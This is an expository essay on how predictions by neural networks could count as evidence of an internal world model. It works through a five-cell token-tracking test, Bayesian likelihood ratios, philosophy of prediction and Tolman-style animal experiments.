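# What prediction by a neural network would count as evidence that it has built a model of its world

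## Why accurate prediction does not settle whether a network has built a model

An artificial neural network is a computing system of many simple connected units that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of the most capable networks learn by prediction. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns to predict the next piece of a text, while other networks learn to predict the next frame of a video or the next move in a game. A network that predicts accurately may have learned regularities that link inputs to outputs, which cognitive scientists call pattern recognition. Or it may have learned to represent whatever produces the data and to predict from that representation, which is model-building.

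*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two approaches to learning, pattern recognition and model-building. It describes learning under the first as the discovery of patterns in data. Under the second, the learner constructs causal models, which represent what brings about what, and uses them to explain what it sees, imagine what could have happened but did not, and plan actions. The paper summarizes the difference as one "between prediction and explanation", and the 2017 journal version defines the pattern recognition approach as the one that treats prediction as primary.

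This makes it hard to judge a particular network, because its predictions are most of what an observer can see. If prediction belonged wholly to pattern recognition, no prediction could count as evidence of a model. But the same article credits infants with a grasp of physics (objects persist, objects are solid) partly because such a grasp lets people predict more accurately. A good model should yield good predictions, though other things can yield them too.

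### Craik's small-scale models

The idea that minds work by modelling is older than artificial intelligence. *What are mental models?* recounts that Charles Sanders Peirce described reasoning as experiment on a mental diagram in 1896, but the best-known statement of the idea comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) counted the power to predict events among the most fundamental properties of thought, and he divided prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, infers other symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. An engineer can use this process to find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge.

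For Craik, a model is a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way "in the aspects under consideration". His example of a model outside the head was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide. It qualifies because it combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows the water level at a given place. Craik added that any such model must break down somewhere because it is different from its object.

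Both halves of that definition matter for neural networks. Whether a machine works like the thing it predicts depends on its internals, so somebody who saw only a list of predicted water levels could not tell whether they came from Kelvin's device or from a clerk copying a printed table. The device also models only some aspects of the tide. If engineers dammed the estuary, it would keep giving the old levels, because nothing in it corresponds to the shape of the coast. Asking whether a network has a model therefore requires specifying what it would be a model of.

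### How a network learns to predict

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers attached to the connections between its units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights, and passes a result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the target (the loss) and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this for millions or billions of examples.

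For a language model the examples are stretches of text, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The task is next-token prediction: the network gives a probability for each possible next token in view of the ones before it,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

After "To be or not to", a trained model should give "be" a high probability. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that builds its representation of each token by drawing on the other tokens in the passage, weighted by relevance. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the network has to connect "it" with "class". Developers usually then fine-tune the network, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies.

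To find out whether a network has done more than memorise, researchers keep some examples out of its training and test it on those. Success on these held-out examples shows that what the network learned carries over to new examples from the same source, but it does not show what the network learned.

Knowing that a language model was trained to predict tokens does not settle whether it has built a model of its world. Training lowers the loss by whatever means are available, and a model of the world may be one of them. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a language model trained only to predict tokens does nothing more than that, so it is a mistake to attribute anything deeper to it. This argument leaves out fine-tuning, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. But a low loss does not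 prove that the network built a model of the world, because it may have used other means instead or as well.

### Accuracy without a model

In several well-documented cases, a network predicted accurately by using a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases without tracking the thing that matters. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes some of these cases in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. In one, researchers trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and it did well on photographs like those it had trained on. They then noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In their collection, photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection would not necessarily expose the heuristic, because rulers would tend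 to appear with malignant lesions in those photographs too.

Mitchell also describes a network that judged whether one sentence logically implies another. It scored very well on a standard test, largely by relying on superficial features such as how many words the two sentences shared. Sentences that share many words often do imply each other, but "the dog bit the man" does not imply "the man bit the dog", though the words are the same. When researchers tested the network on sentences where these features didn't help, its performance dropped sharply.

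Even perfect accuracy would not show that a network has built a model of its world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would be unhelpful to say that this program had a model of the game. Their definition of a world model therefore concerns what is inside the network rather than its accuracy.

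A large language model is not literally such a table. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that these networks produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. A rival explanation that deserves more attention is that the network has learned what Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* calls "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other. One heuristic about rulers is easy to expose once somebody suspects it. A very large stock of heuristics is harder to expose because it can cover most of the cases a tester would think of trying, and in those cases it behaves just as a model would.

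### The objections to the contrast

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Lake and his co-authors in 2017 with 27 commentaries and a reply. Some commentators thought the contrast itself was wrong. Çağlar and Hanson (2017), in *Back to the future*, called it a "meaningless dichotomy". They argued that networks do build models, but that these models are implicit and inseparable from the process of learning. Their example was throwing a low fast ball, a skill that would be hard to write down as a series of rules but that a network can learn from a series of throws. They thought their opponents were demanding explicit representations of objects and relations, and objected that different representations and mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

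This is a persuasive objection to the demand for explicitness, but it does not make the distinction meaningless. A network that relies on rulers and a network that represents something about lesions would both encode their information implicitly, but their predictions would differ once someone removed the rulers. The remark that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour is also a good statement of why accurate prediction leaves the question open. The two sides were closer than the phrase suggests. Lake and colleagues had allowed that neural networks are compatible with model-building, and thought that the large classification networks of the time were the purer examples of pattern recognition.

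Other commentators accepted that people have structured knowledge but disputed where it comes from. The original article proposed that human learning starts from "start-up software", such as an early grasp of physics and of other minds. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, replied that this postpones the hard question of where the software came from. Evolution might explain some abilities, but hardly the ability to read and write characters, which people invented recently. They expected such knowledge to emerge from general-purpose learning over many related tasks. They cited a network trained to translate between several pairs of languages, which could then translate between new pairings of those languages.

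Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind took a position between the two. They agreed that human-like intelligence depends at least in part on rich internal models, including for reasoning, but wanted systems to learn these models themselves, with as little human engineering as possible. They also thought a model should be only as detailed as its tasks require. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is good enough for everyday purposes but too crude for particle physics.

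The four authors' reply sorted the disagreements along three dimensions: nature against nurture, coherent theories against fragments of theory, and symbolic against sub-symbolic representation. The dispute over nature and nurture can be set aside when judging a finished network, since a learned model is still a model. The dispute over symbols can be set aside too, if an implicit model can serve the same purpose as a symbolic one. Coherence is harder to set aside, because a bag of heuristics is a collection of fragments. The later experiments are largely attempts to establish whether a network's fragments add up to one consistent account of its world.

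### Three uses of "world model"

Researchers today usually argue about "world models", a term with no agreed definition. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images are, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. The terms "state" and "transition" help to separate these uses. The state of an environment is everything about its present condition that affects what can happen next. In chess, this includes more than the arrangement of the pieces, because whether a player may castle depends on whether the king has already moved. A transition is the change from one state to the next, given an action or event.

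The term "world model" sometimes means a simulator that engineers train separately. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) divides an artificial agent into a large network that learns to represent the agent's environment and predict how it will change, and a small controller that learns to act using the large network. Li and colleagues note that the model's location in such a system is known because the designers put it there. Its quality still has to be tested. Systems that generate video are also called world models, but a plausible-looking video does not establish that the network that produced it keeps track of states.

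The term "world model" can also mean an internal representation that a network develops without anyone designing a component for it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, define it as a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state. Researchers look for these representations with a probe, a simple function trained to read some fact about the world from the network's internal activity.

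The strongest use of the word "model" is for the causal model that Lake and colleagues had in mind, which has to support answers about interventions, or changes that somebody imposes on the environment, and about things that never happened. Mitchell reports that the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas ranks models of the solar system by the questions they can help to answer. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to each other tomorrow. Only something like a gravitational simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, so evidence that a network has a model like the map is not evidence that it can answer questions of this kind.

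Gupta and Pruthi doubt that a model of states and transitions amounts to understanding, even when it is accurate. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of an imaginary computer, built of dominoes, that tests whether a number is prime. Someone who tracks every domino can predict that a certain one will stay standing when the input is 641. But a record of which dominoes fell does not include the reason, which is that 641 is prime. Whatever understanding is, the example shows that two models of the same machine, one of dominoes and one of numbers, can make the same predictions about what will happen next. Anyone who claims that a network has a model should therefore specify which states the model contains.

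Mitchell quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that a network learns a world model when it learns to predict text accurately, and Quanta Magazine places Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah on the same side. Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the success of language models to approximate retrieval from what they have memorised. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun as saying that these models' skill with language makes people think they are smart.

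### Predictions beyond the familiar cases

Accuracy on familiar cases cannot decide between these positions, because we would expect it under both. For example, suppose that a network learns English only from sentences in which the verb comes straight after its subject, such as "the keys are here" and "the cabinet is open". A rule that makes the verb agree with its subject and a rule that makes it agree with the nearest noun fit these sentences equally well, and they also fit held-out sentences of the same kind. A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" can distinguish the two rules, because the subject rule gives "are" and the nearest-noun rule gives "is".

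Millière and Buckner report an experiment of this kind, in which networks trained only on adjacent subjects and verbs still got the agreement right when many words came between them. The result is informative because matching the verb to the nearest noun works as well as matching it to the subject on the training text, but fails on the test. It is still a modest result, since the "world" here is only the grammar that produces the sentences.

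Statisticians distinguish interpolation, predicting for cases much like the training examples, from extrapolation, predicting where the examples give little or no support. The more careful sceptics about language models accept that they can interpolate but doubt that they can extrapolate. It can be hard to tell which of the two a test requires when a network was trained on a large part of the internet, because the test questions, or very similar ones, may have been in the training data. A network can also fail a test because the task makes some unrelated demand that it cannot meet, so failure can mislead too. Still, some predictions do reach beyond what a network could have learned from the patterns in its data alone. When a model of its world would probably get such a prediction right and heuristics would probably get it wrong, the network's answer is evidence about which of the two it has.

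## Stating the claimed model and choosing a prediction that separates it from its rivals

The claim that a network "has a model of its world" is too vague to test until someone specifies the environment, the states the model distinguishes, the transitions between them, and the range of situations in which the model should work. They also have to name the rival explanations the test should exclude.

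In one very small environment, a token stands on a strip of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 1, and on each turn it moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays put. It cannot move left from cell 1 or right from cell 5. A network receives only strings of moves, such as "right, stay, right, left", and learns to predict the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on this environment, using random legal strings of 100 moves. Suppose somebody claims that one of these networks has learned to track the token's position.

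### Naming the states, the transitions and the range

*From Tokens to States* (2026) formally defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a set of probabilities for the starting state. It then shows that every language model that writes one token at a time fits this definition. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. If "state" can mean the text so far, every such model has a world model, so claiming that a particular network has one rules out nothing about how it will behave.

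On that reading, every string of moves on the strip would be a state of its own, and cells would not come into it. The claim about position is more demanding. Vafa and his co-authors state a claimed model as a set of states together with a mapping that assigns each input to one of them. For the strip, the mapping is a simple formula:

position = 1 + (number of rights) − (number of lefts).

Two strings, even of very different lengths, lead to the same cell if this formula gives the same number for both. The transitions are equally simple. A right adds one to the position, a left subtracts one and a stay leaves it unchanged.

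Distinguishing the world, the data and the model also helps, as Li and colleagues do with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the data are the images from the robot's camera, and the model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The floor plan leaves out almost everything about the room but may contain all the robot needs to steer. In the strip example, the world is the token and its five cells, the data are the strings of moves, and the model is a number from 1 to 5.

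The range matters because a network may have a model that works only in some situations, which Li and his co-authors call a "local" world model. They cite a language model fine-tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain. Researchers found that it represented the state of that domain, but had no evidence that these representations explained anything about how it handled other text. Li and his co-authors speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. For the strip, a reasonable range would be legal strings of up to 100 moves that start in cell 1. A failure after 200 moves would not refute a claim with this range. The tester should fix the range before running the test, because a defender who can shrink it afterwards can explain away any failure.

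The full claim might then be that, after any legal string of up to 100 moves from cell 1, the network represents which of the five cells the token is in and uses this to predict which continuations are legal.

### The questions a model can answer

A claim should also specify what kinds of question the model can answer. A useful guide is Jacob Andreas's ranking of solar system models, which rises from a map to a clockwork orrery to a gravitational simulator. In Mitchell's summary of the ranking, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, a lookup table comes below all three because it contains only memorised answers to a fixed set of questions.

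A map is better than a table because it can be used to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury. An orrery can also give the date of the next eclipse, once someone turns the crank to the right starting position. But its mechanism fixes the sizes and shapes of the orbits, as Andreas (2024) explained in the lecture *Language Models as World Models*. To find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, someone would have to take the orrery apart, calculate the new orbits and rebuild it. The simulator, which Andreas calls an "N-body simulation", can show this, but it needs far more computation and a much more detailed description of the starting conditions.

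Andreas concludes that being a model is a matter of degree. The degree depends on which questions a system can answer and how much work somebody has to do outside the system to get the answers. Testers can easily overlook this outside work. A complete record of the moves contains enough information to find the token, but whoever reads the record has to do the counting. If the tester's equipment does the counting, the test doesn't show that the network can do it.

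On the strip, a network with something like a map could give the token's current cell. A network with something like an orrery could also give the cell the token would reach after "left, stay, left". A network with a simulator could cope with changes to the environment itself, such as a wall between cells 3 and 4 or a rule that each move covers two cells. Tests with ordinary continuations can support the claim that a network has a map or an orrery, but they can't show that it has a simulator, however many are run. In 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries, and thought they moved higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this placement is out of date, but the ranking is still useful.

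### The rivals

The simplest rival explanation is a lookup table. The tic-tac-toe table that Li and his co-authors describe is possible because the game is so short. For the five-cell networks, with up to three moves to choose from each turn, there are about 3 × 10⁴³ legal strings of 100 moves. The training set contained 10 million moves, or about 100,000 strings, so a table made from it would almost never contain a new string of that length. If a network gives correct answers after long new strings, and guessing would not produce them, it cannot be looking them up.

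There are only 14,411 legal strings of ten moves from cell 1, and the openings of 100,000 training strings would include most of them. A test meant to rule out lookup therefore has to use long strings. Long strings also make a looser kind of lookup unreliable, in which the network copies the answer from the most similar string in memory. If one early "stay" becomes a "right", the token is one cell farther along for the rest of the string, even though the other 99 moves are the same.

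A set of heuristics is harder to rule out. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes some that researchers found in a network trained on the board game Othello. One unit was active when a player had just played on square A4, with B4 and C4 occupied, and it helped mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Another unit followed the rule that B4 is empty if it does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. Each rule is sometimes wrong, but many of them together almost always gave the right result.

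Vafa and colleagues report that on the five-cell strip, the top prediction of every network they trained was legal 100 percent of the time. A network that always ranked "stay" first would get the same score without any information about where the token was, because "stay" is legal in every cell. Predicting "left" after a "right" also never fails, because the token cannot then be in cell 1. Vafa and colleagues were right not to treat the score as proof of a model.

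The remaining rival is a coarser model, which represents something about the world but less than the claim requires. On the strip, this would be an end-detector, which uses the string to determine only whether the token is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. That is enough to predict which moves are legal next. This possibility is serious because the same researchers found signs that trained networks do group states by their legal next moves.

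### A test that separates the tracker from the end-detector

Cells 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. If the tester asks only which moves are legal next, an end-detector and a network that tracks position will always give the same answers. Questions about two moves in a row can distinguish them.

| Cell | Legal next moves | "Left, left" | "Right, right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | illegal | legal |
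| 2 | left, stay, right | illegal | legal |
| 3 | left, stay, right | legal | legal |
| 4 | left, stay, right | legal | illegal |
| 5 | left, stay | legal | illegal |

"Left, left" is legal from cell 3 but not from cell 2, where the second step would take the token off the strip. In both cases, an end-detector records only that the token is somewhere between the ends, so it has no basis for answering differently. If it gives the same answer for both cells, one answer will be wrong. "Right, right" separates cell 4 from cells 2 and 3 in the same way. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that any two states that differ in what can follow them have a distinguishing sequence of moves, though it may be much longer than two.

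A program can predict legal next moves almost perfectly without any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and a move is legal unless the column is already full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of states, because full columns are so rare.

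But the same paper proves that if a network is exactly right about the legal next moves after every legal sequence, it also accepts exactly the right longer sequences. On the strip, the tester should therefore ask about "left, left" as a whole, before giving the network either move, so that the network has to answer from what it retained about the original string. If the tester added the first "left" to the string and then asked whether another was legal, a transformer could reread the whole string and work out afresh whether the token was now at the left end, and an end-detector that did this without error would pass.

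A network may also fail questions about pairs of moves because it handles pairs badly, even if it tracks the token's position. The tester can check this by asking the same questions about cells 1 and 5. "Left, left" is illegal from the left end and legal from the right end, so an end-detector should get both right. If the network fails on these too, its failures on the middle cells are not good evidence that it has lost track of the token.

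### How much a correct answer is worth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence comes to support a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this precise. The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result | model) / P(result | rival).

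The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the network has the claimed model, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose the tester tosses a coin to choose between cell 2 and cell 3, brings the token there with a long new string, and asks whether "left, left" is legal. A position-tracker should nearly always answer correctly, but networks make mistakes, so we might give it a 0.95 probability of being right. The answers on cells 1 and 5 would help to check this figure. The end-detector has a 0.5 probability of being right. Each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and ten independent correct answers have a ratio of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. If the tester started with odds of 1:9 against the position-tracker, the odds are now about 68:1 in its favour. A more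 sceptical tester who started at 1:99 would end at about 6:1.

One-step tests can't separate the tracker from the end-detector. Both pass them with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million correct answers would leave the odds at 1:9.

In this test, a wrong answer shifts the odds more than a correct one. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.05 under the tracker and 0.5 under the end-detector, so it divides the odds on the tracker by ten. Nine correct answers and one wrong one give a combined likelihood ratio of about 32, which turns odds of 1:9 into roughly 3.6:1.

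It is also better to balance the questions so that no fixed answer does well. If the tester draws equally from cells 2, 3 and 4, "left, left" is legal two times out of three, so an end-detector that always answers "legal" will be right that often. The ratio for each correct answer then falls to about 1.4, and ten correct answers raise odds of 1:9 to only about 3.8:1. Drawing cells from random play would produce nearly the same mixture, since in the long run the token visits the three middle cells equally often.

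These odds all compare the claimed model with the end-detector only. They would not count against a set of heuristics that happened to answer the same questions correctly, so that rival needs its own likelihood ratio.

#### When the tests are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the results are independent under each explanation. In general, the probability of passing a second test has to take into account that the network passed the first:

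P(both passes | rival) = P(first pass | rival) × P(second pass | first pass, rival).

For example, suppose the tester always brings the token to cell 3 with a string that ends in "right, right", and to cell 2 with a string that ends in "stay, right". A network could then answer every question correctly by using the rule that "left, left" is legal if the last two moves were both "right". If there is an even chance that a network built on heuristics has picked up this rule, its probability of passing all ten tests is about 0.5, rather than 0.5¹⁰ (about one in a thousand). The tracker's probability of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The ratio for all ten tests is then only about 1.2, less than the ratio for one correct answer in the earlier calculation.

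More varied strings would help, but more questions of the same form would not. "Right, right, stay" and "right, stay, right" also take the token from cell 1 to cell 3, and the rule gives the wrong answer after both. A tester should therefore check whether a network could pass the whole series with a single trick before multiplying the ratios.

A tester can also make use of dependence by asking questions in pairs, one about cell 2 and one about cell 3. An end-detector that gives the same answer for all the middle cells can never get both questions in a pair right, and one that guesses at random will get both right a quarter of the time.

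### Does the prediction have to be new?

So far the date of a prediction has made no difference, but many philosophers of science have thought that it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) distinguishes evidence that a theory predicts from evidence that it accommodates, which was already known when the theory was constructed. Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Peirce, Duhem and Popper among its supporters. More recent work usually focuses on whether the theorist used the evidence to construct the theory. On this account, as *State of the field* explains, a theory can successfully "predict" something that people already knew.

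Training fits a neural network to its examples, so correct answers on those examples are accommodations rather than predictions. A researcher can also fit a description of the network, such as "it tracks position", to behaviour they have already seen. Testing the network on a new string of moves guards against memorisation, but it does not stop the researcher from adjusting the description afterwards.

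#### The case for novelty

William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more exact version of this argument by Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the random-looking results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results in advance, and the first 99 predictions come true. We would have much more confidence in the second person's prediction of the last toss. Reciting known results is no evidence of a reliable method, but someone who was guessing would have only a (1/2)⁹⁹ chance of predicting 99 tosses correctly, so the second person is much more likely to have a reliable method than to be guessing.

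Hitchcock and Sober give another reason, based on overfitting. Real data contain errors, so a theory that fits them too closely has probably fitted some of the errors too. There is less reason to suspect this if the theory succeeds on data that its author did not use.

#### The case against giving it extra weight

John Stuart Mill replied to Whewell that successful predictions would impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes had a more useful explanation of their appeal. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it. The extra support comes from that reason, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made first.

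In Colin Howson's example, an urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Somebody draws many tickets, putting each one back, and then proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was made to fit them. Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Whether somebody predicted the tosses or watched them then makes little difference, because the pattern itself gives us a reason to expect the next toss to follow it.

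In these examples, novelty matters when it is a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism, and it seems right for testing networks. A lookup table would almost certainly pass a test on a string from the training set, so the likelihood ratio against the table is close to 1. The table would probably fail on a long, new string, which makes the ratio high. Because the ratio already reflects novelty, adding a bonus for it would count the same advantage twice.

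This assumes the tester can estimate how likely the rivals are to pass. With a large language model, the tester often does not know what was in the training data or how the developers tuned the network, so newly written questions are a sensible precaution. Roger White similarly argues that even well-informed scientists cannot be certain how reliable their methods are, so they can still learn something from predictive success.

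#### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's notion of a severe test is closer to what a tester needs. A test is severe to the extent that a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if the hypothesis were false. In the likelihood ratio, this means a low probability of passing under the rivals. Asking for the legal next move after a new string of 100 moves is a novel test, but not a severe test of the claim about position, because an end-detector would pass it easily.

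A test can also be severe without being novel. Mayo gives the example of calculating the average test score of a class from the scores of all its students. The resulting hypothesis about the average was constructed to fit the data, but it could hardly fit them if it were false.

Searching for a success after the fact often destroys a test's severity. Mayo discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Similarly, a network that is only an end-detector and guesses on the middle cells has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten questions in a row. If a tester runs a hundred sets of ten questions and reports only the best one, the chance that at least one set is perfect rises to about 9 percent. The tester should therefore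 decide in advance how many questions to ask and report all the results.

### Models that make the same predictions

Even a severe test excludes only the rivals that would probably have failed it. Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence may not settle what we should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the example of curves on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Adding a point excludes infinitely many of these curves but still leaves infinitely many.

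Some rival models make the same predictions, so more observations of the same kind can't separate them. Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Similarly, a network might represent a token moving along a fixed strip, or a fixed token with the strip sliding beneath it in the opposite direction. It might count cells from the left end or from the right. These all give the same predictions about which strings are legal. The claim that the network tracks position should therefore leave out these details unless there is a separate way to test them.

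Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that philosophers had made too much of such cases. What scientists can observe changes as their instruments improve, so theories that make the same predictions today may not do so later. This is a good reply for neural networks, because researchers can examine and alter a network's internal activity as well as record its answers. Two explanations that make the same predictions about every legal move may make different ones about that internal activity. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, goes further and attributes the belief that all evidence underdetermines theory to an "impoverished account of induction".

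The more pressing difficulty for a tester is that there may be a rival nobody has thought of. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this objection to the idea of a crucial experiment, one that would refute one theory and so prove the other. Refuting the theory that light consists of particles would not prove that light consists of waves, because light might be something else. The odds of 68:1 have the same limitation, because they only compare a position-tracker with an end-detector, and the network may be neither.

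Duhem also pointed out that a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed another planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but there was no such planet, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the orbit. Someone who believes that a network tracks position can likewise attribute a failure to the wording of the question, and may be right. This explanation can be tested. If the wording caused the failure, the network should also fail on cells 1 and 5, and should do better on the middle cells when the tester rephrases the question.

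## Tests taken from research on animals and infants

Rats and infants cannot explain what they know, so psychologists have had to infer it from their behaviour. A rat that runs through a maze faster every day might be learning where things are, or only when to turn. In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists favoured the simpler explanation. They thought experience strengthens connections between stimuli and responses, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that they liked to compare the result to a telephone switchboard. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought rats learn something more like a map.

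An animal can get faster with practice either by learning habits, which link stimuli to responses, or by building a model, which it uses like a map. Tolman and his successors therefore had to find situations in which habit-learners and model-builders would behave differently.

### Learning without a reward

*Tell me why* describes an experiment that Tolman and Charles Honzik reported in 1930, in which they ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. One group found food at the end from the first day, and its times improved. Another group never found food and improved very little. The third group found none until the eleventh day.

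If rats learn only habits, the late-fed rats should have improved gradually once the food appeared, as the always-fed rats had done at the start. If they had been learning the layout during those ten days, they should have improved almost at once. In fact they caught up with the always-fed rats and then ran even faster. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats' knowledge did not show until they had a reason to use it.

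The rats may have formed habits during the first ten days, because getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself. But they improved little in that time, so anyone who holds this view would have to explain why the habits were so much stronger than the rats' behaviour suggested.

### The shortcut maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, rejected Tolman's earlier definition of when a rat expects food at a place. In effect, that definition required only that a hungry rat run down the path on which it had trained. A rat that had merely learned a habit would do the same, so the difference between the expectation and habit theories was "purely terminological". Under the new definition, a rat expects food at a place if it takes the path that points straight there when the trained path is blocked.

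In training, the rats crossed a round table, entered an alley on the far side, and turned left, right and right again before a final stretch to the food. Each rat made this trip five times. For the test, the experimenters blocked the alley and arranged 18 straight paths around the table. A rat that had learned a habit should prefer the paths closest to the old alley, while one that had built a model should choose path 6, which ended a few inches from where the food had been.

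Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 percent) ran to the end of path 6, and only 9 percent took the two paths nearest to the old one. The experimenters counted choices among 12 of the paths, so random choice would have put four or five rats on each.

A lamp just behind the food could have guided the rats, since it was the only light in the room and was still there during the test. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light reached the rats at a different angle on path 6 than in training, and that only five rats took the paths on either side of it, where the light was much the same. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that the rats mistook path 6 for the trained path, but it doesn't rule out that they simply headed for the lamp, because path 6 led towards it.

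Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested this with 60 people in a virtual copy of the maze. Without a lamp, people did not choose the most direct path to the goal. With a lamp above the goal in both phases, they were more likely to head towards it. When the experimenters moved the lamp by 90 degrees for the test, people neither followed it nor went to the old goal, so they were not just walking towards a light. People can learn the layout of a place, so their failure to take the direct path also shows that a creature capable of building a model may not have built one after seven trips along a corridor.

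A rat's turning habits can also look like shortcut-taking. After experimenters removed the visual cues, rats still tended to take paths on the side where the food had been. This tendency disappeared when training included equal numbers of left and right turns and ended with a left turn.

The original result has not replicated well. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 percent of the experiments. In 32 percent they favoured paths next to the trained one, as we would expect of habit-learners. The lamp does not explain much either, since it guided choices in only 6 percent.

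Duvelle and Grieves also criticise the scoring in 1946. Tolman's team ignored the six shortest paths, which led away from the food, and if a rat chose one of these, they counted its next choice instead. This cannot account for the whole result. Only eight rats chose a short path, and four of them then chose path 1, so at most four of the 19 choices of path 6 were second choices, and at least 15 were first choices. The 1946 rats did favour path 6, but the reason is unclear, and most animals tested later have not shared the preference.

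The design is still useful, and Vafa, Chen and colleagues have used detours to test a network trained on taxi routes. Anyone who uses it should remove cues that mark the goal, balance the turns in training and repeat the test in several layouts.

### Changing what a reward is worth

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a test in which rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds. A rat that had only learned a habit should keep pressing, because pressing itself never led to illness, but a rat that had built a model should press less if the lever produces the pellets it now dislikes.

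Two controls make this outcome devaluation test informative. The lever produced no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn during it that pressing led to pellets they disliked. The test also compared rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets with rats that had come to dislike the free ones, so illness alone could not explain a difference. The rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed less. In later experiments by Adams, rats with much more training on the lever kept pressing, which suggests that the same kind of animal can use a model early in training and a habit later.

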